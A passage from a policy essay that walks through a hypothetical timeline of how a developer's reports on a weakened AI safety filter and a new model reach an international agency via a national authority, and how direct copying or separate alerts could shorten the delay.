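Most realistic arrangements would be slower, because findings would go from the developer to a national authority and then to the agency. Suppose the developer tests its filter weekly and finds the weakness on day 49. It reports the weakness within five business days, as under the EU's Code, and does the same for its first internal use of B. The national authority takes 30 days to review each report and sends the agency a summary every 30 days. The agency's staff need two weeks to assess each summary, and its board meets every 91 days.

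| Step | Weaker safeguard | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the national authority | Day 56 | Day 77 |
| Authority finishes its review | Day 86 | Day 107 |
| Agency receives the summary | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Agency's staff finish their assessment | Day 104 | Day 134 |
| Agency's board meets | Day 182 | Day 182 |

Nobody in this chain is especially slow, yet the board first discusses B six weeks after it goes on sale. Sending reports through the national authority delays the agency by 34 days on the safeguard and 43 days on B. If the developer copied the agency on each report, the staff would finish with the safeguard on day 70 and with B on day 91, in time for that day's board meeting.

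States would object that a full copy contains the secrets they want to protect. They could send the alert and the file separately. An alert that names the developer, the date, the type of change and its likely severity would reveal very little, and the authority could keep the technical file until it had finished its review.

Each time a report is passed on, someone may also decide that it is unimportant. If the developer, the authority and the agency each recognize and pass on a real problem four times out of five, the board hears of it about half the time. Information about Boeing's expansion of MCAS was lost in much the same way, between officials at a single regulator.

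The agency could avoid the chain for the safeguard by testing model A through customer accounts of its own, and would probably know by day 43. It could not do that for model B, which has no customers until day 140.
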